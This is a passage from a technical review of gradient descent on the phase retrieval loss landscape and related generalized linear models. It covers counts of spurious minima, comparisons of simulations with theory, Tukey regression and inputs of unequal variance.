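Both diagonal entries are positive, so the curvature is positive along both axes. But the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the descending direction lies diagonally between the axes. In phase retrieval, the Hessian couples the signal direction to all the others, and the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue has a nonzero overlap with the signal but is not parallel to it.

At α = 6.5, for example, the bound on minima has a complexity of about 0.007. Ignoring smaller factors, the average number of points is

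- e^(3.6), or about 36, at d = 512,
- e^(70), or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, at d = 10,000.

The first number is only a rough guide, since a neglected factor such as √d would be about 23 at d = 512. At d = 10,000 the exponential dominates such factors. At α = 6.5, typical points at every loss in the band have a negative eigenvalue, so gradient descent can leave them towards the signal, even though the landscape would seem full of traps from the count alone.

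The value 4.39 is less certain as the point where the last minimum disappears, because the stability check at each loss covers only the most numerous points. Rarer points with a different label law could remain stable past this value, and Maillard and colleagues leave the search for them to later work.

### Average and typical numbers

The Kac–Rice formula gives an average over data sets. If the average is small, Markov's inequality rules minima out. The number N of minima is a whole number, so

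P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

With a complexity of −0.01, the average number of minima is about e^(−0.01d), which is 0.006 at d = 512 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at d = 10,000. The probability that a data set has any minima is at most this average.

A positive complexity proves much less. Suppose a fraction e^(−0.01d) of data sets have e^(0.017d) minima each and the rest have none. The average is then e^(0.007d), as in the example at α = 6.5, but at d = 10,000 only about one data set in 10⁴³ would have any minima.

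The quenched complexity, which is the average of log N divided by d, describes a typical data set better, because rare data sets with huge numbers of minima hardly affect it. It can never exceed the annealed complexity. How much the two differ depends on the model:

- In pure spherical spin glasses, random landscapes with terms of only one degree, mathematicians have proved that the number of minima stays close to its average, according to *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals* (2023).
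- For a related landscape, Ros and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, find that the two complexities agree without a signal and differ once a signal is present.
- *How to count in hierarchical landscapes* (2022) gives a case in which the annealed count must be misleading. For one landscape that mixes terms of degree two and four, it predicts that the minima run out well before the dominant saddles do. This is impossible for a bounded function.

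The second case is the most relevant here because phase retrieval has a signal. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) likewise warns that rare events may bias the annealed complexity in inference problems.

To calculate the quenched complexity, physicists apply the Kac–Rice formula to p points at once, which gives the average of Nᵖ. They then extend the result from whole numbers p to p = 0, using the fact that (Nᵖ − 1)/p approaches log N as p goes to zero. This extension is the non-rigorous step of the replica method. The overlaps between the p points enter as additional unknowns. In 2019 Maillard and colleagues derived a quenched formula of this kind for generalized linear models. For phase retrieval, the 2026 paper solves only the annealed version. According to the paper, a quenched calculation would probably lower the predicted threshold for gradient descent.

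The value 7.49 may be too high, because the bound includes points that have a negative eigenvalue and because the average may come from unusual data sets.

### How much of this is proved

The formula for all critical points is close to a theorem. Maillard and colleagues proved the version without a signal in 2019 and sketched the extension to a signal. Asgari and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the Hessian is extremely unlikely to have eigenvalues too close to zero, a technical condition they consider plausible in many cases but hard to prove.

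Their own proof avoids the assumption by adding unknowns. Besides θ, they treat all the predicted projections ŷᵢ and true projections yᵢ as variables, and add the equations ŷᵢ = xᵢ·θ and yᵢ = xᵢ·θ*. With θ and the projections fixed, every equation is linear in the inputs, including the zero-gradient condition. The enlarged system is therefore Gaussian, and the classical Kac–Rice formula applies. Much of the technical work arises because the variables must also satisfy certain relations among themselves, so the count takes place on a curved surface.

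The result is a proved upper bound on the average number of minima, including for models whose labels depend on several projections. Asgari and colleagues tested it on convex losses, where the answer is easier to check. For strictly convex losses, the bound identifies a single label law and so gives the estimate's exact accuracy in the limit of large d. They expect the bound to be sharp more generally if the Hessian at the counted points has no negative outliers. In phase retrieval, this condition fails over much of the relevant range of α.

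The theorem does not apply directly to the normalised loss. It requires the first derivative of the loss to change at a bounded rate, but the curvature weight (12ŷ² − 4y²)/(a + y²) grows without limit as ŷ grows. The reduction to a few numbers and the thresholds in the table were calculated with the rigour usual in theoretical physics. Maillard and colleagues believe a full proof is within reach. They cannot guarantee that the equations have only one solution. They never found a second one for minima, but for the count of all critical points they found two in a small range of α, where the typical loss jumps from one branch to the other.

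### Another route, through the lowest loss

Stojnic (2025), in *Phase transition of descending phase retrieval algorithms*, looks for a threshold without counting critical points. The length of θ is free, and the main analysis uses the loss (|ŷ| − |y|)². For each overlap and length, Stojnic asks how low the loss can get when θ is otherwise free to vary. In the limit of large d, the answer depends only on those two numbers, so it forms a surface over the plane of overlap and length. Stojnic calls this surface the parametric manifold. Its funneling points are the points towards which it leads a descent.

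Stojnic calculates the surface using random duality theory, which replaces a minimisation over random data with a simpler random problem. The plain form of the method gives only a bound on the lowest loss, because the two problems do not have exactly the same value. A "lifted" form improves the bound. At low α the surface has several funneling points, and at higher α only the one at the signal remains. Stojnic identifies this change with the transition from failure to success for descending algorithms, including gradient descent.

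This is doubtful for plain gradient descent, because the surface shows only the lowest loss at each overlap and length. Gradient descent can stop at a minimum well above that value, and the surface would not show it. The Kac–Rice calculation predicts such minima on the equator for the normalised loss, where typical minima lie above the lowest ones. So even if the surface has a single funneling point, gradient descent from a random start may not reach the signal.

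Stojnic's simulations do not test that case either. They alternate plain gradient descent with a barrier version, which adds a penalty to keep the estimate within a chosen region. At d = 300, the hybrid's observed transition is fairly close to the predicted one. Stojnic also finds that the length of θ is critical for both the hybrid and plain gradient descent. That length is fixed on the sphere, where counting minima gives a threshold of 7.49, so the two thresholds belong to different problems.

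## 2026: simulations against the theory, from random and warm starts

The counting calculation predicts the properties of the minima where failed runs of gradient descent end, and the sample ratio α above which typical minima no longer trap the descent. Maillard and colleagues tested both predictions in their 2026 paper, using simulations from the equator and from warm starts.

### Pinning the overlap

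Most of these simulations use the normalised loss with a = 0.01 and d = 512, so α = 4 means 2,048 samples. The step size is 0.0002, small enough that reducing it further does not change the success rate. For each combination of α and starting overlap q₀, Maillard and colleagues did 1,000 to 2,400 runs, each with new inputs and a new starting point. A run counts as a success if its final overlap is above 0.99 in absolute value.

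Each run has two phases. For the first 60,000 steps the overlap stays at q₀, because after every step they replace the estimate by

θ ← q₀θ* + √(1 − q₀²) θ⊥/‖θ⊥‖,

where θ⊥ is the part of θ perpendicular to the signal. They then release the estimate, and ordinary gradient descent continues for up to 108,000 steps. Bonnaire and colleagues had introduced this procedure for q₀ = 0. It uses θ* itself, so it can test a theory but cannot recover an unknown signal.

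At q₀ = 0, pinning prevents the early successes that occur only in finite dimension.

The pinned state is not exactly a minimum, since the slope towards the signal need not be zero there. This slope is the average of ℓ′ᵢyᵢ, and it is small on the equator. The pinned descent depends on the sizes of the true projections yᵢ but not on their signs, so the signs remain independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The terms therefore mostly cancel, leaving a slope of about 1/√n. After the release, this slope gives the estimate a small overlap with the signal, of the same order as that of a random start.

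When q₀ is positive, the signs matter and the terms no longer cancel, so the slope towards the signal stays of order one even in infinite dimension. A free descent would therefore leave q₀ immediately. Besides removing a finite-size effect, pinning here produces a different kind of warm start, in which the part of θ perpendicular to the signal has already adapted to the samples.

This probably makes recovery harder. If the normalised loss behaves as the squared loss did in Mignacco and colleagues' runs, a pinned start needs more samples than a fresh start with the same overlap.

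### The minima where failed runs end

To compare failed runs with the theory, Maillard and colleagues grouped those whose final overlap was within 0.05 of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. In all three groups, the average loss lies inside the predicted band of minima over the full α range they explored, and closely follows the predicted loss of typical minima.

The simulations help identify which minima trap gradient descent. In the matrix–tensor model of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the highest minima are also the most numerous, so the effects of height and number could not be separated. In phase retrieval, the highest minima are not the most numerous, and the failed runs end near the most numerous ones.

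One would expect this if all basins of attraction were about the same size. An increase of 0.01 in complexity multiplies the number of minima by about 170 at d = 512 and by about 10⁴³ at d = 10,000. The basin sizes are still unknown, but nothing in the simulations suggests that differences in size outweigh such differences in number.

Maillard and colleagues then compared the minima near the equator with the predictions at α = 3.5 and α = 4.5. The distributions of the Hessian eigenvalues, the curvature weights and the pairs of projections (ŷ, y) all agree closely with the predictions, including in the tails. The one visible difference is at a curvature weight of zero, where the predicted density has a sharp peak that the simulations do not resolve. The peak comes from samples whose true and predicted projections are both close to zero. The agreement is equally good for a = 1.

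These agreements are not independent, because the label law determines both the loss and the distribution of the weights. The Hessian spectrum provides a further test, because its prediction also assumes that the remaining parts of the inputs are independent of the weights, even though the descent used those same inputs to choose θ. The measured spectra support this assumption, which the 2020 theory of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also needed. That theory took its label law from the one-step replica method, which Maillard and colleagues find less accurate, even qualitatively, for both the label law and the spectrum.

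### Fitting the labels with zero overlap

An estimate can match most of the labels while containing no information about the signal. The labels fix only the size of each projection, so about half the signs can still be wrong.

At α = 3.5 and d = 512 there are 1,792 samples. In a state pinned to the equator, yᵢ is as likely to have the opposite sign to ŷᵢ as the same sign, so the product ŷᵢyᵢ is positive in about 896 samples, with a standard deviation of 21, and negative in the rest. The average of these products is therefore close to zero even when every ŷᵢ² is close to yᵢ².

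The estimate achieves this fit by using its many coordinates to memorise the samples. If each |yᵢ| were given a random sign in advance, a linear regression of the signed values on the input components perpendicular to the signal would explain a fraction d/n of the sum of squares, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of samples. That is 29% at α = 3.5. Gradient descent can fit more because it can move each ŷᵢ towards either yᵢ or −yᵢ, whichever makes the other samples easier to fit. It ends near one of the 2ⁿ sign patterns that the inputs happen to fit unusually well.

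Such a fit does not generalize to new data. For a = 1 and α = 3, typical minima on the equator have a training loss of about 0.096, but an estimate with zero overlap has an average loss of 1.93 on fresh samples, about twenty times as much.

### Three regimes from a random start

If typical minima are the ones that trap the descent, a random start should have three possible outcomes in the limit of large d. For a = 0.01 they are:

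| Sample ratio | Typical minima on the equator | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below their instability, which lies between 2.76 and 4.39 | marginally stable | the descent is trapped |
| From their instability to 7.49 | saddles with a downhill direction related to the signal | the descent escapes and recovers the signal |
| Above 7.49 | none | the descent recovers the signal |

Maillard and colleagues define the measured transition as the range of α over which the success rate rises from 30% to 70%. With at least 1,000 runs per setting, sampling error in the success rate is below two percentage points, so the width of this range mostly reflects how gradually the success rate rises with α at d = 512.

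For a = 0.01 and starts pinned to the equator, this range agrees very well with the point where typical minima are predicted to become unstable. It is also consistent with the value of about 4.0 from the finite-size analysis in the journal version by Bonnaire and colleagues. So gradient descent starts to succeed at just over half of 7.49.

The instability predicts only that the descent leaves the equator, which is weak recovery. The descent could still stop at a minimum with a larger overlap, but in the simulations from the equator, every run that achieved weak recovery reached the signal.

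Maillard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent succeeds while exponentially many minima remain, well before the landscape becomes trivial. Their stability calculation makes this less clear than the comparison with 7.49 suggests. Above α ≈ 4.39, most of the points still counted are saddles, so the clearest evidence of success while stable minima remain comes from the interval between about 4.0 and 4.39. At d = 512 this interval spans only about 200 samples, and finite-size effects could easily shift the measured transition by that much.

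The failed runs at α = 4.5 also show that the transition is gradual at this size. According to the infinite-dimensional calculation, typical minima at every loss in the band are already unstable at this α, yet some runs still end near the equator. Just above the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is close to zero, so some of these runs may be escaping too slowly to finish within the step limit.

### The less clear case of a = 1

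For a = 1, the calculation predicts that typical minima become unstable at α = 5.94. In the simulations at d = 512, the success rate rises from 30% to 70% between α = 4.15 and α = 5.20, a range entirely below the prediction.

The theory describes the minima as well for a = 1 as for a = 0.01, so the discrepancy is only in the transition. Maillard and colleagues point out that the success curve for a = 1 is not sharp at this dimension, and that their definition of the transition may not suit it. When a curve rises slowly, the α at which it reaches 50% can still change a lot as d grows.

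Comparing several dimensions gives a better estimate. In the limit of large d, the success rate should jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so increasing d should lower the success rate when α is below the threshold and raise it when α is above. Curves for different d then cross near the threshold, whatever the success rate is there. For a = 1, Bonnaire and colleagues estimate from a finite-size analysis that the transition is near α = 5.55, about 0.4 (7%) below the prediction.

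### How a warm start lowers the threshold

A warm start has a stronger average pull towards the signal. For a = 0.01, the average loss at overlap q is about

(1 − q²)(34.0 − 30.5q²).

At d = 512, a random start typically has an overlap of 0.044, where the slope along the sphere is 5.7. At an overlap of 0.4, the slope is 40, seven times as large. Unlike the slope at a random start, the slope at 0.4 does not shrink as d increases.

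Gradient descent also has fewer places to get stuck at a positive overlap. At d = 512, the part of the sphere near overlap 0.4 is smaller than the part near the equator by a factor of about e⁴⁵. A critical point at positive overlap also requires sampling noise that exactly cancels the average loss's slope towards the signal, which becomes less likely with more data. The average loss has no such slope on the equator.

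Maillard and colleagues' calculation shows the effect at overlap q = 0.4 for a = 0.01. The complexity of all critical points with this overlap is positive at α = 4, reaches zero at about α = 4.55, and is negative at α = 5. Above about 4.55, a typical data set therefore has no minima, saddles or maxima with overlap 0.4.

The value 4.55 is a safe upper limit for this overlap, but gradient descent should need fewer samples. Near the transition, a small fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues at typical critical points are negative. In high dimension, even a small fraction means many downhill directions, so the last critical points to disappear would not have trapped gradient descent. The minima disappear no later than the other critical points, and they can become unstable before they disappear.

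Even if there are no critical points at overlap 0.4, a run that starts there can move to another overlap and get stuck. Maillard and colleagues found that the total complexities decrease steadily as the overlap grows, so above α = 4.55 there should be no critical points between 0.4 and the signal either. Their numerical method becomes unreliable close to q = 1, but outside that region the run could get stuck only if its overlap first fell below 0.4.

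### The map of successes

Maillard and colleagues plotted the measured success rates for a = 0.01 against both α and q₀. As q₀ rises from zero, the α needed for success falls rapidly, as expected, but it falls faster than the α at which typical minima are predicted to become unstable. The two values nearly coincide on the equator (q₀ = 0). As q₀ grows, gradient descent succeeds at α increasingly far below the prediction.

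Part of the difference arises because a run does not stay at the overlap where it was pinned. Once α is large enough, even the failed runs end at an average overlap above q₀. While the overlap is pinned, gradient descent can lower the loss only in the other directions. After the release, the estimate also moves down the slope towards the signal, until it reaches a point where sampling noise cancels that slope.

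The counts also include some low-loss minima away from the equator. For a = 1 and α = 3, typical minima on the equator have a loss of 0.096. At half that loss, the calculation predicts no minima on the equator but exponentially many, on average, in a band of larger overlaps. Gradient descent can therefore still encounter minima as its overlap grows, at a lower loss than the typical minima on the equator.

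A fair comparison should use the overlap of the minima where the descent stops, so Maillard and colleagues drew a second boundary, replacing q₀ with the average final overlap of the failed runs. Suppose that runs pinned at an overlap of 0.2 start to succeed at α = 3, and that the failures there end at 0.3 on average. The corrected map then compares α = 3 with the predicted threshold for 0.3, which is lower than the one for 0.2. This correction narrows the gap between simulation and theory, but a clear difference remains.

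The correction is also approximate, because it uses only the runs that failed, and the successful runs may have passed their last obstacle at a different overlap. An average can hide large differences between runs that started at the same q₀.

### Possible causes of the remaining gap

Maillard and colleagues suggest that the likely causes are finite-size effects and the use of the average number of minima instead of the typical number. Either could make gradient descent succeed at a lower α than the calculation predicts.

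The evidence for finite-size effects comes mainly from starts at the equator. For a = 1, the estimated transition was between 4.15 and 5.20 using d = 512 alone, but rose to 5.55, closer to the theory, using several dimensions. The map for warm starts was computed at only one value of d, and Maillard and colleagues note that finite-size effects become harder to control at large overlaps. Repeating the map at two or three larger values of d would show whether its boundary moves in the same way.

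The step limit cannot explain the gap. Some runs counted as failures would have succeeded with more steps, so the limit can only raise the measured threshold.

The second possible cause is that rare data sets dominate the average count. The calculated label law would then describe those data sets, and the minima in an ordinary data set could become unstable at a lower α.

However, this effect is probably small near the equator. The simulations use ordinary data sets, and the minima they find there closely match the predicted label law. At overlaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the published comparison covers only the loss, and it includes no larger overlaps. The theory is therefore least tested where the gap is widest, and the average count could be less reliable there.

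A mismatch between the calculation and the experiment may add to both effects. The calculation finds the typical minima at a fixed overlap, while a released run changes its overlap and its fit to the samples together, so the minima it encounters may not be the most numerous ones at the overlap it reaches. But pinning probably makes warm starts less successful than fresh ones. Without the pinned phase, success might begin at even lower α, which would widen the gap.

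### What the map implies for a spectral start

In practice, a warm start usually comes from a spectral estimate, the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. With the simple cut-off from the earlier example, Lu and Li's formula gives an overlap of 0.4 at α ≈ 1.65 and 0.72 at α = 4.55. Looking up these overlaps on the map may not reliably show whether gradient descent will succeed.

The calculation of where critical points are absent covers every point on the sphere, including points chosen using the data, so it also applies to a spectral estimate. Just above α = 4.55, a spectral estimate with overlap 0.72 lies well inside the region where the calculation finds no critical points except the signal. From there, gradient flow on the loss with a = 0.01 should reach the signal unless its overlap first falls below 0.4.

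The measured success rates don't carry over to spectral starts in the same way. They come from estimates that started in a random direction at a given overlap and then adapted to the samples during the pinned phase. A spectral estimate depends on the data differently, because the samples with the largest weights pull it towards their inputs. Its label law, and with it the gradient and the Hessian, can therefore differ from those of a pinned start with the same overlap. Chen and Shen's equations for a spectral start contain extra terms for this reason.

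For a = 1, gradient descent from the spectral start of Bonnaire and colleagues recovered the signal once α reached about 2.14, compared with about 5.5 after pinning at zero overlap. The full map exists only for a = 0.01, so we cannot use these runs to compare a spectral start with a pinned start at the same overlap.

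## 2018–2026: noisy labels and other generalized linear models

With exact labels, the signal fits every sample exactly, and α is the main control parameter once the loss is fixed. Label noise makes the signal strength a second control parameter. No estimate fits the noisy data exactly, and the loss is lowest at some distance from θ*. So it makes more sense to ask whether runs from different starts end at the same point, and how far that point is from the signal.

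### From the average loss to the data

In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016, journal version 2018), Mei, Bai and Montanari proved general results for smooth losses whose average has a simple shape. One of their examples is binary classification, where the label is 1 with probability σ(x·θ*) and 0 otherwise. Here σ is a smooth increasing function such as the logistic curve, and the loss is the squared difference between the label and σ(x·θ). This loss is not convex, but its average has only one minimum, at the signal. They prove that with at least C·d log d samples, the loss on the data also has only one minimum within a large ball. Gradient descent then converges to that minimum in a number of steps that does not grow with d.

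The proof shows that the gradient and the Hessian on the data are close to their averages at all points of the ball at once:

1. At a fixed θ, the gradient on the data is an average of n independent vectors. If their tails are no heavier than Gaussian, the chance of an error longer than t is at most about e^(C₁d − C₂nt²).
2. A grid with spacing h has about (1/h)^d points in a ball of radius one. Adding up the chances over the grid, the error is below t at every grid point once nt² exceeds a constant times d log(1/h).
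3. Between grid points, the gradient changes by at most h times a bound on the curvature. This bound may grow like a power of d, so h has to shrink like a power of d, and log(1/h) becomes a multiple of log d.

The largest error anywhere in the ball is therefore of order √((d log n)/n), and the Hessian's error has a similar bound. Suppose that the length of the average gradient is bounded away from zero except near the critical points of the average loss, and that near those points every eigenvalue of the average Hessian is bounded away from zero. Once the errors are smaller than half these margins, each critical point of the average loss corresponds to exactly one critical point of the loss on the data, with the same index.

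Phase retrieval with the squared loss does not meet these conditions, because its gradient is heavy-tailed and it has a sphere of saddles with flat directions. The loss must also be smooth, which rules out the loss |ŷ² − y²| that Wang and colleagues studied.

The argument cannot locate a threshold in α. At fixed α, the bound on the error grows like √(log n). Even without the logarithm, the error would not vanish, because its typical length at any single point is a constant divided by √α. The proof must also cover the case where the largest error occurs where the average loss is flattest, although a large error there need not create a minimum.

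Mei and colleagues tested the classification result with 100 data sets for each pair of n and d, running gradient descent from 10 random starts on each. They counted a data set as a success if the end points differed by less than 0.01. The success curves for different d, plotted against n/(d log d), cross and steepen as d grows, which suggested a sharp threshold of order d log d. But log d only rises from 4.6 to 6.9 between d = 100 and d = 1,000, so it is hard to rule out a threshold at constant α from such curves. Many of the failed runs also ended on the boundary of the ball instead of at a second minimum inside it.

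### A constant number of samples per dimension

Montanari and Saeed removed the logarithm by counting minima with the Kac–Rice formula. Their result covers generalized linear models with noisy labels. It allows θ to have any length but requires the curvature weight of the loss to stay between fixed bounds, which excludes both the squared and the normalised loss of phase retrieval.

Linear regression with a general loss shows how the calculation works. The label is Y = y + ε, where y = x·θ* and ε is noise. Let v = ŷ − y be the error in predicting the true projection, so that the loss on a sample is ℓ(v − ε), and let ρ be the distance between θ and θ*. At a point chosen without looking at the data, v is Gaussian with variance ρ². At a minimum, v and ε have some other joint law ν over the samples. The expected number of minima with this law and distance is at most about e^(−nΦ), where

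Φ = max over s of { H − E log(1 + sw) + (1/2α) log(e α s² A/ρ²) }.

Here H is the relative entropy of ν with respect to the Gaussian law, w = ℓ″(v − ε) is the curvature weight, and A is the average of ℓ′². Apart from a factor of −α, this is the complexity from the phase retrieval calculation, with s in place of 1/λ and without the terms for the sphere. The law ν must satisfy E[vℓ′] = 0, because the slope towards the signal vanishes at a minimum. The bulk of the Hessian's spectrum must also lie at or above zero. As in phase retrieval, minimising Φ over all such laws reduces to a search over a few numbers.

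Montanari and Saeed call it "rate trivialisation" when Φ is never negative and equals zero for only one law and one distance. Minima with any other law or distance are then exponentially unlikely, so all minima have nearly the same training loss and the same distance from the signal. This is weaker than having a single minimum, because several minima could share that law and distance, though Montanari and Saeed expect only one.

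To show that Φ is not negative, one can insert a convenient value of s, since the maximum is at least as large as the expression at any allowed s. With s = ρ/√(αA), the expression becomes the relative entropy between ν and one particular law. To draw from that law, take a Gaussian g with variance ρ² and an independent noise value ε, and choose v to minimise

(v − g)²/(2s) + ℓ(v − ε).

One can think of g as the prediction error on a sample that the fit has not used, and of v as the error after the fit has adjusted to that sample. A relative entropy is zero only if the two laws are equal, so this is the only law that minima can have. The two unknowns follow from

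ρ² = α s² E[ℓ′²] and E[w/(1 + sw)] = 1/(αs).

This value of s is allowed only when ρ is at most √A/(2L), where L is the largest size of the curvature weight. More distant minima require another argument. If v were Gaussian, E[vℓ′] would equal ρ²m, where

m = E[ℓ″(ρZ − ε)]

and Z is a standard Gaussian. This is positive wherever the average loss slopes down towards the signal. A minimum needs E[vℓ′] = 0, so its law must differ clearly from the Gaussian one, and H must exceed some positive number. The other terms in Φ can lower it by at most an amount of order (log α)/α. Once α is large enough, Φ is therefore positive, and the required α does not depend on d.

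For linear regression, the theorem guarantees rate trivialisation above any α⋆ that satisfies

α⋆ > (9L²/m²) log(4e ρ²L²α⋆²/A₀)

for all ρ from √A₀/(2L) up to the radius of the ball under study, where A₀ is a lower bound on A. Since m cannot exceed L, the first factor is at least 9. At the smallest ρ, the logarithm equals 1 + 2 log α⋆. These two facts alone force α⋆ above about 90 for every loss. The result proves that a constant number of samples per dimension is enough, but the actual threshold can be far lower.

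Maillard and colleagues say their version of the method extends easily to other generalized linear models, but their numerical results are for phase retrieval.

### Regression that ignores outliers

Montanari and Saeed worked out the threshold for the Tukey loss, which statisticians use when some labels may be badly wrong. For a residual t = v − ε and a cut-off c, it is

ℓ(t) = (c²/6)[1 − (1 − t²/c²)³] if |t| ≤ c, and c²/6 otherwise.

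Its slope is t(1 − t²/c²)² up to the cut-off and zero beyond it, so samples with very large residuals have no influence on the descent. A convex loss cannot level off in this way. The curvature,

(1 − t²/c²)(1 − 5t²/c²),

is 1 at t = 0 but negative for residuals between 0.447c and c, with a lowest value of −0.8.

Far from the signal, most residuals exceed the cut-off and fall on the flat part of the loss, so hardly any samples contribute to the gradient. The calculation allows exponentially many minima there, at a higher training loss. The theorem therefore covers only a ball around θ* with a radius fixed in advance, and the guaranteed α⋆ increases with that radius.

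In the simulations, c = 1 and the signal has length one. The noise is A or −A with probability 0.49 each, and 10A or −10A with probability 0.01 each. Here A is the size of the ordinary noise, not the average of ℓ′². At a signal strength of 2.73, A is about 0.35, so the outliers are about ±3.5, far beyond the cut-off. They account for two thirds of the noise variance but contribute nothing to the gradient at θ*.

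### The conjectured threshold

To estimate where trivialisation really happens, Montanari and Saeed solve the two equations for ρ and s numerically and check whether

α E[(sw/(1 + sw))²] ≤ 1.

This is the condition for the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum to lie at or above zero. At a signal strength of 2.73, the left side rises to 1 as α falls to about 5, and they find no stable solution at smaller α. They conjecture that this value of α is the exact trivialisation threshold, α_tr. As α approaches α_tr from above, the gap between the spectrum and zero closes at the predicted minimum, which becomes marginally stable.

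Two further calculations support the value of 5. In simulations with n = 10,000, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of the descent approaches zero as α falls towards 5. Near the same α, the zero of Φ as a function of ρ stops being a local minimum. Neither calculation proves that there is only one minimum for α between 5 and the much larger α⋆. The theory also allows a few isolated negative eigenvalues below the bulk, though Montanari and Saeed don't expect them above α_tr.

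The main experiment used d = 200 and 30 data sets at each combination of α and signal strength. On each data set, Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent from 30 random points on the unit sphere. They measured the largest distance between any two end points and counted the distinct clusters, treating two end points as the same if their relative distance was below 0.001. Above the predicted curve α_tr, the runs on a data set nearly always ended at the same point, while below it they ended at very different points. Slow convergence does not explain the spread, because every run stopped when its gradient fell below 10⁻⁹, well before the limit of 100,000 steps.

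More noise moves the threshold to larger α. The curvature of an ordinary sample at the true signal helps explain why:

| Ordinary noise A | Signal strength | Curvature weight at θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.35 | 2.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.447 | 1.68 | 0 |

As the noise grows, ordinary residuals move towards the part of the loss that curves downwards, so the average curvature falls and the descent needs more samples to keep the bulk of the Hessian above zero. If A lies between 0.447 and 1, the signal is a local maximum of the average loss, so minimising this loss with c = 1 would not recover θ* even with unlimited data. A larger cut-off would restore the positive curvature but let more outliers influence the fit.

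### Why phase retrieval behaves differently

In Tukey regression, gradient descent starts to behave well at about the α where theory predicts the landscape becomes simple. In phase retrieval, it succeeds at a smaller α, where the landscape still has exponentially many minima.

Part of the difference comes from symmetry. The labels in linear regression change when θ* changes sign, so the average loss has no flat equator. It depends only on the distance ρ, and its slope is ρm. A random start on the unit sphere is at a distance of about 1.41 from the signal, where this slope does not shrink with d. The overlap therefore becomes clearly positive within a fixed number of steps, without needing an outlier in the Hessian.

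Success here means only that all runs on the same data end at the same point, which lies at a positive distance ρ from θ* for any fixed α. At d = 500, the measured distances and training losses closely match the predictions when α is above α_tr.

Below α_tr, runs can give useful estimates even when they disagree, unlike the phase retrieval runs that end near the equator. Montanari and Saeed approximate the typical error of these estimates by finding the distance at which the lowest minima should lie. The approximation matches the simulations reasonably well, but it is not exact because rare data sets dominate the expected number of minima in this range.

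### Many minima that are almost equally good

Below α_tr, the loss may have many well-separated minima of nearly the same depth, a situation physicists call replica symmetry breaking. Finding the lowest minimum may then take exponentially long, so in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, Montanari and Zhou (2026) calculate how low a loss an efficient algorithm can reach and how well its estimate works on new data.

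Their simplest model has labels

Y = √S·φ(y) + ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and S is the signal strength. The estimate maximises the correlation between Y and σ(ŷ) on the unit sphere. The functions φ and σ may differ, since the true rule is usually unknown.

They construct an algorithm with two stages. The first uses approximate message passing to find a vector with overlap q and squared length b, which is at most 1. The second adds many small steps, perpendicular to one another, until the vector has length one. These steps improve the fit to the training data but leave the overlap at q. Rescaling the first-stage vector to length one would give an overlap of q/√b, which is at least as large, so the second stage fits noise and loses accuracy compared with rescaling.

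The formulas become simple when there are many samples, each with a very weak signal, so that α tends to infinity and S to zero while K = αS stays fixed. Write h(q) for the average of φ(G)σ(G′) and f(t) for the average of σ(G)σ(G′), where G and G′ are standard Gaussians with correlation q and t respectively. For the best choice of b, the correlation on the training data, divided by √S, is

h(q) + (1/√K) [ √((b − q²) f′(b)) + ∫ √f″(t) dt ],

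with the integral running from b to 1. On new data, only h(q) remains. The other terms come from fitting the noise in the training labels, and the factor 1/√K in front of them falls as the amount of data or the signal strength grows.

Suppose σ combines the first and third normalised Hermite polynomials with weights 1 and 2, so that f(t) = t + 4t³. If the final overlap is 0.5, the best b is 0.63, and stopping after the first stage would have given an overlap of 0.63 after rescaling.

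Montanari and Zhou compared the theory with gradient descent on the sphere at d = 100 and α = 200, averaging over 100 runs. Gradient descent's overlap and training performance closely match the predictions for the two-stage algorithm, both when φ and σ are the same and when they differ. Message passing that uses the true rule for the labels reaches a clearly higher overlap, especially at small K. In these examples, gradient descent fits the training data about as well as Montanari and Zhou expect any fast algorithm to, so its lower overlap is mostly due to the objective it maximises.

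They prove that the two-stage algorithm reaches these values. Based on related models, no polynomial-time method is expected to do better. The general theorem also assumes that the label gives first-order information about the signal's direction, so it does not cover phase retrieval.

### Inputs of unequal variance

All the thresholds so far assume that the inputs have the same variance in every direction. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) study phase retrieval when the variance λᵢ of the i-th input component is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1. Images and text embeddings often show a similar decay, with high variance in a few directions and low variance in many others.

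They follow gradient flow on the average squared loss and leave the length of θ free. The variances add up to one, and θ* is scaled so that the true projection y has variance one. Let p be the variance of the prediction ŷ, and u its covariance with y. The average loss is

3p² − 2p + 3 − 4u².

Its only minima are still ±θ*, but the components of θ now move at different speeds:

dθᵢ/dt = λᵢ [4(1 − 3p)θᵢ + 8uθ*ᵢ].

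Two equations, for p and u, describe the whole descent when the variances are equal. Here the variances differ, so the rate of change of u depends on a sum weighted by λᵢ², whose rate of change depends on a sum weighted by λᵢ³, and so on. Braun and colleagues approximate this infinite chain of equations separately in each of three phases.

First, u grows from its small initial value to a constant. This still takes a time of order log d, but u grows faster for larger a because the strong directions are learned quickly. Next, p and u approach their final value of 1. They are guaranteed to come within δ of 1 in a time of order δ^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/δ), or δ⁻⁴ log(1/δ) for a = 2. During these two phases, the squared error averaged over all components of θ hardly changes, since most components have small variances and have barely moved.

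In the last phase, the squared error of component i decays like e^(−16λᵢt). For a = 2 and large d, the time scale is about i²/9.7, or about 10 for the tenth component and 100,000 for the thousandth. The loss is close to zero long before the descent has learned the weak components, because errors in those components barely affect the predictions. A larger a thus speeds up the escape from a random start but slows down full recovery.

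These calculations use the average loss, so they don't give the α at which spurious minima appear or disappear. But they show that gradient descent can take a very long time to recover the signal even on a landscape without spurious minima.
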